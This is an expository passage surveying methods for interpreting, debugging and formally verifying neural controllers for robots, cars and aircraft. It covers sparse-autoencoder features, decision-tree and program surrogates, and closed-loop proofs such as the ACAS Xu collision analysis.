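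People then try to name the features, often by looking at the moments when each is most active. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, starting from a fixed list of concepts such as "gripper closing next". A feature is named after a concept only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active. It keeps the name only if, in new episodes, the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active.

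Even when a feature's name passes this test, strengthening the feature may not move the robot as the name suggests. Ahmed and colleagues held named features at a high value while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, this worked as expected for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, holding the feature for movement along $+x$ at a high value reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. The feature correctly predicted upcoming movement along $+x$, but strengthening it made the arm move the other way.

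An autoencoder can also lose information that the policy needs. To check this, researchers replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the robot. Grant and colleagues tried one version that reconstructed the activations for each movement separately and another that first averaged them over all the movements in a batch. For π0.5, the averaged version accounted for over 95% of the variance ($R^2 > 0.95$), but task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

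A reconstruction of a policy's internal activity can have a high $R^2$ and still omit everything that determines the robot's movement. Suppose the activity is $h = (10z_1, z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary independently with variance 1, and the movement depends only on $z_2$. A reconstruction that keeps the first component and drops the second has an $R^2$ of $100/101$, or about 0.99, because $R^2$ measures the share of variance reconstructed, whether or not the policy uses it.

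The damage from averaging varied widely between models:

| Model | Success without autoencoder | Each movement reconstructed separately | Averaged over movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found an even sharper contrast in the original OpenVLA. Their autoencoder accounted for 99.9% of the variance at one middle layer, yet replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction cut success from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each component of a movement from 256 discrete values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors build up as the robot moves.

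Researchers can avoid most of this damage by keeping the original activations and adding only the change that an edit makes. This is convenient for steering, but whatever the autoencoder failed to capture still affects the policy, and the named features do not describe it.

### Steering speed, height and the choice of object

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered OpenVLA without training an autoencoder. Certain neurons each add a fixed vector to the activations, and comparing that vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. The researchers selected groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose words suggested "fast" or "slow", and held those neurons' activations at a fixed value while the robot ran.

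Across ten long LIBERO tasks, fixing the "fast" neurons moved the arm 27.73% farther on average than fixing the "slow" ones. Both edits fix the same number of neurons at the same value, so general disruption probably does not explain the difference. The effect ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so in some settings there was practically none. Editing neurons related to "up" in the later layers displaced the arm about 12 times as far as editing them in the early layers. Häon and colleagues also steered a physical UR5 arm, after fine-tuning its policy on recordings that varied in speed or lifting height without the instruction mentioning it.

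Jin and colleagues used the path of the robot's hand to find the key moments of each task, such as grasping and releasing. They ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments, then switched off the top ones one at a time. In OpenVLA, this cut the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, while switching off random features had no clear effect (68.7%).

In π0.5, switching off a feature in the vision-language network changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points on average, while switching one off in the action expert reduced it to between 0 and 15%, depending on the layer. Switching off features chosen for one task hurt other tasks almost as much, so these features probably support movement in general rather than any particular event.

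Useful changes in how a robot moves may not show up in its success rate. Strengthening one feature in π0.5's action expert by half made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and a different feature on another task added 7.2 centimetres. The robot completed all 50 of these trials. The first feature came from a random sample, not the ranking, so the researchers found it by trying features out. They also limited the strength of their edits on a physical robot, because strong edits had made the simulated arm unstable and could endanger people near a real one.

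Making a robot choose a different object takes more coordination than making it lift higher. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes features with three dimensions each, designed for quantities such as position that don't vary along a single line. Changing two or three of these features made a robot told to pick up one object put a different one in the basket in 56 of 60 trials, compared with 45 of 60 for ordinary autoencoder features. The objects and basket were in new positions each time, so this policy was evidently not replaying a fixed path. The policy that failed with the moved basket would be worth testing in the same way.

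### From diagnosis to repair

None of these studies reports using a diagnosis from activations to fix the diagnosed failure. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* comes closest. It identifies a feature in π0.5 that is active when the robot recovers from a missed grasp, and uses it to locate recoveries in the training data. It then retrains the policy without the training signal from those moments, which was 1.38% of the total.

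To test the result, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average time rose from about 3 seconds to 13, compared with 4 when they had left out random moments instead. (The paper's main text gives a larger rise, from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds.) The retrained robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. These tests verified the change and suggest that the feature had identified the data that taught the robot to recover. But the change removed a useful behaviour. Leaving out data might remove a bad habit in the same way, but it could not supply the varied basket positions that a policy needs to learn.

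Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) repaired a related failure in *Breaking Lock-In*. They found that policies fine-tuned on few demonstrations can become locked in to the objects and positions they were trained on, and stop responding properly to new instructions. Their method limits how much fine-tuning changes the part of the network that processes images, and steers the policy while the robot runs by contrasting the new instruction with the trained one. This helped the policies follow new instructions in simulation and on real robots. The repair did not come from reading activations and finding the faulty part.

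Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in the image-processing part, while Grant and colleagues attribute it to the later part that generates movements, because their probes still decode the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. But a policy can represent its instruction perfectly and still get the basket's location wrong. The successful repair somewhat supports the first explanation, but it doesn't settle the question because it also changed how the policy runs.

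Grant and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues, who raised success in three VLAs by pushing one layer's activations towards patterns from successful episodes. This method may be useful in practice, but it can improve a robot without showing what was wrong with it.

### Partial coverage and the case for looking inside

An auditor who searches a controller for dangerous features could easily miss one, so finding none is weak grounds for approving it. Suppose a car's policy has a dangerous response that occurs in one episode in 10,000. The autoencoders of Jin and colleagues each learned from about 500 episodes, and a sample of that size would contain no example of the response about 95% of the time ($0.9999^{500} \approx 0.95$). The largest collection in these studies, with 45,344 episodes, would miss it only about 1% of the time. Even if the sample included the response, the autoencoder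 would have to learn a separate feature for it, and somebody would have to recognise that feature.

The method of choosing features creates further gaps. Jin and colleagues point out that their ranking depends on the movement of the robot's hand, so it can miss an object slipping from the gripper. In Grant and colleagues' tests, removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28 to 92% of cases, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. Removing one feature linked to a dangerous behaviour might therefore leave that behaviour intact. The named features also depend partly on chance. Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on OpenVLA from different random starts, and the two shared 81 to 83% of their named features. Retraining the policy itself could change more.

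Researchers disagree about how general the features are. Swann and colleagues found that most features in π0.5 and OpenVLA were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes, and classed at most one in ten as general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to averaging the activations at each moment before training the autoencoder, and to having people name features by inspection. Using separate activations and a fixed naming rule, they found feature names in OpenVLA that also held on a task absent from the autoencoder's training data. This suggests that better methods can find more general features, although the names still come from a list the researchers wrote in advance.

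Supporters of these tools argue that watching a robot often doesn't show why it failed. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. The policy may have had the wrong estimate of the bowl's position, or it may have sent the command to close too early. If the feature for closing is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, they conclude that the command came too early. Grant and colleagues offer a rougher rule for models that have a vision-language network and a separate action expert. They treat a confident movement to the wrong place as a sign of a fault in the action expert, and a failure to commit to any movement as a sign of a fault in the vision-language network.

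Partial coverage is also less of a problem for debugging than for a guarantee. An engineer trying to explain a known failure can benefit from a single useful lead, and can test it by editing the feature and running the robot again. So far the leads are not very reliable. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model diagnose failures from the record of active features, and it identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in their list of concepts, which they plan to extend with more stages of the task. The features were much better for detecting that something was going wrong, which makes them useful inputs for failure alarms.

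## Controllers written as trees or programs

Naming the features inside a network is slow and leaves much of its behaviour undescribed. An alternative is to train a surrogate, a readable controller that imitates the network, and perhaps let it control the machine in the network's place. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of comparisons. A tree for the car at the crossing might compare the pedestrian's distance with 20 metres, then the car's speed with 5 metres a second, and end at a leaf that holds the action "brake". Each comparison and each leaf is one node.

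### How VIPER trains a tree

Later work often uses VIPER as its baseline, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER needs a trained network and an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward if the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the network then takes over. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. (In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network acts.)
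2. Look up the action the network would take in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from all the data, favouring states in which a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

The first two steps come from an earlier method called DAGGER, and they address the closed-loop problem by training the tree on the states that its own mistakes lead to. VIPER's addition is the weighting in the third step. If $a^*$ is the network's choice, the weight of a state is

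$$w(s) = Q(s,a^*) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake there.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 recorded states are on an open road, where a wrong action loses 1 point, and 10 are at the crossing, where it loses 500. The tree is too small to match the network in every state. Tree A is wrong in all 10 crossing states and agrees with the network 99% of the time. Tree B is wrong in 50 open-road states and agrees 95% of the time. Plain imitation would select A, although its mistakes lose 5,000 points and B's lose 50. Weighting each state by the points a wrong action loses raises the crossing's share of the training sample from 1% to about 83%, so training will probably place the tree's few comparisons there.

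The weighting made the trees much smaller on the Atari game Pong. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes, respectively.

### A proof that the ball always comes back

Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly because computers can prove things about them. Their clearest example is a toy version of Pong with one paddle at the bottom and walls on the other three sides. Its state is five numbers: the ball's position $(x, y)$, its velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ and the paddle's position $x_p$. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the paddle is 8 units long. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in testing. By the rule of three, though, even 50 perfect games would be compatible with a loss rate of about 6%.

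The property to prove is that the ball never reaches the bottom ($y = 0$) at a point the paddle does not cover ($|x - x_p| \ge 4$). Because a game can go on forever, the researchers analyzed a single bounce. They proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, which is how long the slowest ball takes to travel down and up again. Each return puts the ball back among the starting states, so the same argument applies to every later bounce.

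A tree makes this claim practical to check. Each leaf covers a region with fixed boundaries, and the game's motion is also piecewise linear, so the claim can be written as a large combination of linear inequalities. The Z3 solver then searches for a starting state that violates the claim. If none exists, the claim is true for all of the infinitely many starting states.

Bastani and colleagues found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They used it to identify a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added a comparison at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem, without any change to the tree. For a car, the equivalent might be stronger brakes. After each repair they ran the solver again, and it proved that the controller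 never loses. Every run took less than about 5 seconds.

This is a complete case of debugging, and the final check covers every starting state in the stated set, but only in a game with no friction and a limited range of ball speeds. The researchers could not attempt the same proof for the real Atari game because they had no equations for its motion.

### When a result about the tree applies to the network

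The toy Pong tree failed on the counterexample, but the network that taught it did not. Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether the network fails on other counterexamples. The proof about the repaired tree gives no assurance about the network.

A proof about a tree applies to the machine only if the tree runs it, or if someone has bounded how far the network's actions can differ from the tree's. Suppose a proof shows that a tree, braking at 6 metres per second squared from 30 miles an hour, always stops the car at least 2 metres before the crossing. If the network's braking is within 0.5 metres per second squared of the tree's in every state, the stopping distance grows from 15.0 to about 16.3 metres at most, and the car still stops in time. But the bound must hold in every state the network can reach, and proving that requires the difficult analysis of the network that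 the tree was meant to avoid. Agreement in 99% of recorded states is not enough, because the network and the tree might disagree at the crossings.

A tree can also earn the same reward as the network without choosing the same actions. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) compared VIPER's trees with their own design, which uses a linear formula to choose or blend several small trees. They measured reward and fidelity, the percentage of moments at which the imitator takes the same action as the network. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, both designs reached the maximum reward of 200, but VIPER's fidelity was 97% and MoËT's was over 99%. At 97% fidelity, the tree keeps the pole up for a 200-step run even though it pushes the cart in the opposite direction from the network about six times.

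On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the network earned a reward of 191. Controllers trained to imitate it scored higher, with about 215 for the best VIPER tree and over 260 for the best MoËT controller. A high reward therefore doesn't show that a tree closely copies the network, which matters only if the network will stay in control and the tree is meant to explain it.

A tree that will replace the network doesn't need to imitate it. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search directly for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward. On a grid of slippery ice with holes, their tree scored 0.68, where 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible, while a VIPER tree of the same depth scored 0.19. VIPER had used some of its few comparisons to copy the teacher in a part of the grid that the small tree never reached. But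 the direct search needs a complete description of the task and scales badly. On tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, it scored only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER scored 0.80.

### Programs written by language models

Some ideas are awkward to express as a tree of thresholds but easy to write as code, such as "aim for where the ball will be in five steps". Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write Python controllers for Atari games and revise them after watching the results. One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stayed still within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8, and the record of the game showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model changed the target to

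$$y_{\text{target}} = y + 5v_y$$

and reduced the 8 pixels to 4. The next game's score was +18. Anyone who has played Pong can see why this helped, which is rarely true of a change to a network's parameters. Many revisions were less successful, and 72% of the games scored below the best earlier result in the same run.

The comments in such programs need checking too, because they are a kind of stated reasoning and only the code determines what the controller does. A comment in the winning Pong program describes the paddle as holding a central position when there is no ball, but the code leaves the paddle where it is.

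Readable code has also helped to repair a physical robot. In *HuGo* (Choi, Ye et al., 2026), a language model wrote programs that choose a humanoid's walking speed, hand positions and body height, while a fixed neural network turns these commands into joint movements. One program pressed a button in 90% of simulated trials but only 20% of real ones. The model inferred from recordings of the real robot that the hand was stopping a few centimetres short, and added a margin to the target. After three rounds of improvement the success rate was 90%, though with only 10 trials per version.

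The model was less successful at diagnosing a box-lifting program. It identified that the robot was knocking the box off its stand, but did not connect this with how the arms approached. A short hint about geometry from the researchers raised the best programs' success rate in simulation from 25% to 72%.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough check of such programs. A language model wrote controllers for a simulated steel mill, which thins a hot slab by rolling it several times. For each pass, the program chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The best program scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple handwritten controller, but it broke the force and torque limits more often (13 times against 4 in 81 test cases).

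This program is readable but could easily mislead. Its "conservative" branch would split the last reduction into two gentler passes, but it never runs, because an earlier line returns an answer whenever the remaining reduction fits into one pass. A reader who missed that line would think the controller was more cautious than it is.

Careful reading could catch this in one program, but a single search produces dozens, each with practically unlimited possible inputs. Siboni and colleagues therefore built an automated audit that combines code checks, Z3 proofs and random tests, and takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program. For all 174 programs they audited, it proved that the controller never rolls the steel thinner than the target, exceeds the limit on a single reduction or requests a negative reduction.

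A controller that does nothing also has all three properties, and the best program sometimes stalled. In one test with a target of 2 millimetres, it got the slab down to 5.400015 millimetres. The remaining 3.400015 was just over the 3.4 then permitted in a single pass, so the program commanded a reduction of about 0.5 millimetres instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 millimetre, so nothing changed, and the program repeated the command until the run ended. It stalled in 5 of 42 tests outside its usual conditions. None of the audit's 11 properties required progress, though the researchers say a one-line addition would have caught the problem.

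The audit tool wrongly flagged 22 programs. For 63 others, including the best one, it reported an invalid proof that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The best program can request a reduction of 2.0 millimetres at a thickness of 7.00 but only 0.7 at 7.05. The tool had kept outdated values for code it couldn't translate for the solver, so its proofs applied to a different program from the one being audited. Siboni and colleagues corrected these faults before publishing their final results.

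### Inputs, size and human readers

All these controllers rely on measurements from another system. The Pong controllers received the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, and the humanoid's program got its positions from a motion-capture system. In a car, a neural network would usually have to extract such numbers from camera images. If that network misses a pedestrian, a tree with a provably correct braking rule will not brake, because the proof covers only how the tree responds to the numbers it receives.

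Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained trees for image-based Atari games, using a network to compress each set of screen images into 16 numbers. They report that the trees generally outperformed linear models and that the method kept performance competitive. But a rule like "if feature 7 exceeds 0.3, go left" isn't very informative unless somebody knows what feature 7 measures, so people still have to work out what the network's features mean, although there are only 16 of them.

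Harder tasks also tend to need bigger trees. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, VIPER's tree came close to the network's score (4,014 against 4,189), but it had 9,757 nodes. One reason is that an ordinary tree compares one quantity at a time, so it has to approximate a diagonal boundary with many small steps. Vasic and colleagues avoid this by allowing weighted sums. Their CartPole controller is a single rule, which pushes right if

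$$2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64\theta + 25.33\omega > -1$$

and left otherwise, where $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. It is certainly short, but few people could tell from it how far the pole will lean. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, instead let the user cap the number of rules, though they tested this only on CartPole and two similarly simple tasks.

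How well people can follow a large tree depends on whether they need to trace one decision or check the whole policy. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves. If it were balanced, a person could trace any one decision in about nine comparisons, which is manageable. Checking the whole policy would mean understanding 385 rules and how they work together over a game. Vos and Verwer consider even 68 comparisons very complex for a person. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) cites Donald Michie's observation that chess experts struggled to understand a program whose full explanation was a complex tree.

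Small trees seem to help people predict what an agent will do. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a study in which 231 people predicted an agent's actions more accurately from a tree than from a description in words, although they preferred the description. There seem to be no published studies of how well people follow trees with several hundred nodes.

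### Should high-stakes controllers always be readable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. As Vos and Verwer summarise her case, an explanation cannot capture the full complexity of an opaque model, so it can mislead the people who rely on it. She also disputes the common assumption that a readable model must perform worse. Vos and Verwer's results support her on small problems, where trees with at most seven comparisons came close to the best possible performance in 8 of 13 tasks.

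Opponents can reply that these tasks are tiny and that a readable controller may perform much worse on a hard one. If cars with readable controllers injured more people than cars with opaque ones, requiring readability would be difficult to defend. A readable controller can also be wrong, as the stalled steel program shows.

Writing a controller as a program does not necessarily make it more robust. In earlier experiments with a racing simulator, programs completed unfamiliar tracks on which neural networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for speed and retrained the networks. Of the 13 networks that learned to complete the first training track, 10 finished one unfamiliar track and 9 finished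 another. All four that learned to complete the second training track finished both of its unfamiliar tracks. However, most of the retrained networks (30 for the first track and 15 for the second) never learned to complete their training track.

Rudin's rule seems most practical where a few measured quantities describe the situation, as in a steel mill. In a car that relies on cameras, engineers could currently apply it only to the part that plans the manoeuvre, after a network has identified the objects in the scene. That could still make failures much easier to investigate. Engineers could check a log of the planner's inputs to see whether it had received a pedestrian's position and, if it had, look for the planning rule responsible.

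## Proving that a controller is safe

The toy Pong controller that the solver proved safe was only a small decision tree. Most robots and cars run neural networks, and several tools can now prove properties of a network directly.

Every such proof needs a model of the system, a written property and a set of starting states. The model describes how the state $x$ changes under a controller $\pi$:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)).$$

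For the car at the crossing, $f$ models the brakes and the sensor delay, the property is that the car stops in time, and the starting states are the approach speeds and distances that the guarantee covers.

Engineers often write properties in temporal logic, which adds symbols such as $\square$ ("at every step") to ordinary logic. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use this property for a car approaching a stopped vehicle:

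$$\square_{[0,T]}(d_t \ge 0) \wedge (d_T \le 3.5).$$

The distance $d$ must never fall below zero, and at the final step $T$ the car must be within 3.5 metres of the vehicle. Without the second condition, a car that stopped far too early would pass.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Consider a network that sets the car's braking $b$ from the pedestrian's distance $d$ in metres, using two hidden neurons and an output:

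$$h_1 = \max(0, d-5), \quad h_2 = \max(0, d-15), \quad b = 6 - 0.3h_1 + 0.3h_2.$$

The controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared within 5 metres of the pedestrian, and eases off to 3 at 15 metres and beyond. Suppose we want to prove that the braking $b$ satisfies $b \ge 3$ for every distance from 0 to 25 metres. This is easy to see here, but for a network with thousands of neurons, a computer has to calculate bounds that cover all the inputs at once.

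The crudest method tracks each neuron's range separately. Since $h_1$ lies between 0 and 20 and $h_2$ between 0 and 10, the braking is at least $6 - 0.3 \times 20 + 0 = 0$. This bound is much too low because it combines $h_1 = 20$, which occurs only at 25 metres, with $h_2 = 0$, which occurs only within 15 metres.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a leading tool that avoids this mistake by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

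$$\alpha z \le \max(0,z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The lowest possible braking depends on the upper line for $h_1$, which is $0.8d$, and the lower line for $h_2$, which is $\alpha(d-15)$:

$$b \ge 6 - 0.24d + 0.3\alpha(d-15).$$

The minimum is 0 with $\alpha = 0$ and 1.5 with $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ the terms in $d$ cancel, so $b \ge 2.4$ at every distance. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to this search for the best slopes.

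A bound of 2.4 is still too low, so the tool splits the range in half. Between 0 and 12.5 metres, $h_2$ is always zero and the bound rises to 3.75. Between 12.5 and 25 metres, $h_1$ is always $d-5$, and $\alpha = 1$ gives exactly 3. Both halves satisfy the property, so it holds for the whole range. The tool can also split on whether a neuron is on or off, and the "beta" refers to how it uses that choice to tighten the bounds.

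For larger networks, the calculation runs backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and takes about as long as computing a gradient. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool also searches for counterexamples. If it runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

The proof about the braking network is correct, but the car can still hit the pedestrian. Suppose the car is travelling at 13.4 metres a second when the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, and the sensors take half a second to respond. The car starts braking 18.3 metres away, but it brakes too gently and hits the pedestrian at about 3 metres a second. Full braking would have stopped it about 3 metres short. The proven property covers only single outputs of the network, but avoiding the pedestrian depends on what happens the whole time the car is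 approaching.

### Proofs about a whole run

One way to cover a whole run is to calculate which states the system can reach. Starting from a set $X_0$, the verifier computes a set for each later step that contains every possible next state:

$$X_{t+1} \supseteq \{f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in X_t\}.$$

If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for that many steps. The sets usually include states the system cannot reach, and this excess grows with each step. An overlap is therefore inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach the unsafe states.

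A barrier function can prove safety for an unlimited time. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive in a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. The proof has to show that, throughout the safe set,

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\gamma h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ under the controller and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. At the edge of the set $h$ is zero, so it cannot fall any further and the system stays inside.

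For the car, a natural choice is $h = d - v^2/12$, the distance that would remain after stopping at full braking. Its rate of change is $-v(1 - b/6)$. At 15 metres and 13.4 metres a second, $h$ is almost zero, but the small network brakes at only $b = 3$, so $h$ falls by 6.7 metres a second. The failed condition shows that the controller brakes at half strength when it needs full braking.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system settles at a target, such as the middle of a lane. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must shrink at every step:

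$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(x_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ falls to at most 12% of its initial value in 20 steps. A suitable barrier or Lyapunov function is often hard to find. Li and colleagues describe training one alongside the controller and using the verifier's counterexamples to correct both.

### Collisions in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action, when another aircraft approaches. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that took up about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, and the system selects one based on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude.

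The networks became one of the most popular tests for verification tools. Most research using them checked properties of a single output, such as a requirement that the network advise a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proving such a property doesn't show that the turn will prevent a collision, or that the network won't reverse its advice a few seconds later.

Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole encounter in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed, in the system's favour, that its sensors were perfect, that its aircraft followed the advice immediately, and that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They counted a collision whenever the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. The aircraft always started more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

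Bak and Tran's method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one. They divided the possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each group, one second at a time. At each step, they kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. If the search reaches a valid starting state, a collision is possible in the rounded system. If every group runs out of earlier states first, the rounded system is safe.

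The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the system advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, its aircraft was already moving out of the other's path, and the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. Just then, the angle to the other aircraft passed from $-180$ to $+180$ degrees, which is the same direction but a very different input to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

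Ordinary simulation would have missed many of these cases. For encounters that began at different altitudes, random simulation produced an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs. Across 100 batches of that size, no collision involved an ACAS Xu aircraft flying faster than 343 feet a second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet a second.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when its aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks without rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet a second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could in principle fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

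The proofs about single outputs were correct, and the collisions do not contradict them. A network can advise a turn whenever the property requires one and still steer the aircraft into a collision, so proving that property does not establish safety.

### How large a system a proof can cover

Closed-loop verification has become much faster since then, but the systems are still small. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a tool that combines the splitting method described above with bounds on the system's physics. They tested it on 12 verification competition problems whose controllers receive the state directly instead of inferring it from images. The table shows seven of them.

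| Problem | State variables | Steps | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | Proved |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | Proved |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | Proved |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | Proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 15 s | Property false, reachable states computed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | Inconclusive |

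CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, more than any of the five other tools compared. In four of those 10, the property was false, so CLIPPER only calculated the reachable states. It proved six of the eight true properties, all for systems with at most six state variables. Systems with few variables can also be difficult, such as the docking problem, which has four. CLIPPER describes reachable states as boxes aligned with the axes, and these fit badly when the true set rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns.

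### When a learned model replaces the camera

Cameras make verification much harder because there is no equation for what a camera records in each state. Researchers therefore train an image generator to use instead. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used such generators to verify an emergency-braking system with only two state variables, the car's speed and its distance from a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second.

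The researchers divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres a second into 10,000 cells. To verify a cell, they had to prove that the car would stop in time from every state in it, whatever images the generator produced. A single simulated collision was enough to mark a cell as unsafe.

With greyscale images and an existing generator, they verified 6,536 cells and found collisions in the other 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. With colour images and a new generator, they had resolved 82% of the cells after 550 GPU-hours and estimated that resolving all of them would take about 3,600.

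Most of the unsafe cells probably do not reflect a fault in the controller. The researchers found collisions in 35% of the cells, but no controller could stop the car in time from roughly 32% of the range. The second figure comes from the stopping-distance formula $v^2/2a$, with the simulated car slowing at about 7.9 metres per second squared at full braking.

Making a system easier to verify can make it less accurate. In 10 GPU-hours, the researchers verified 120 cells when a small convolutional network estimated the distance, but only 10 cells when a larger network did. The larger network used attention, the mechanism behind most current language models, and had an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the smaller one.

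All these proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. They apply to a real car only if the generator can also produce what the real camera would show, or at least everything that would affect the controller. The colour generator scored 0.82 for structural similarity to unseen images from a driving simulator, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.49 for the previous generator. However, Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera. For example, if the generator never produces a pedestrian half hidden by a van, the proof doesn't cover that situation.

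Researchers disagree about how much variation a generator should include. Geng and colleagues' generator produces only one image for each state, because random variation with no physical meaning makes the bounds needlessly wide. It gave bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a generator with random variation, and checking a box of starting states over 20 steps took less than a second. Akinwande and colleagues object that a single image per state leaves out changes in the surroundings. Their generator varies the image through a few physical quantities, such as lighting, which seems better for a car that drives in different conditions.

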